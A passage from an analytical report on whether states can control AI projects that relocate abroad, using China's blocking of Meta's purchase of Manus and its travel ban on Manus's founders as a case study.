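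A project fleeing another state could rent openly if the United States didn't object, since Nvidia, the banks and the landlord would have little reason to refuse it. Its people would be its weak point. The nearest case is Manus, an AI start-up founded in Beijing. Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned its two Singapore-based founders to Beijing, questioned them and told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

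In April, China ordered Meta and Manus to undo Manus's $2 billion sale to Meta. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that the ban forced Manus to cancel the sale. China managed this even though Manus was based abroad, its employees had already joined Meta, and investors had reportedly been paid. But Manus was never ordered to stop work, and it kept operating after the sale collapsed. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can exert power over founders who have moved abroad, but weak evidence about whether it could shut down their computing.
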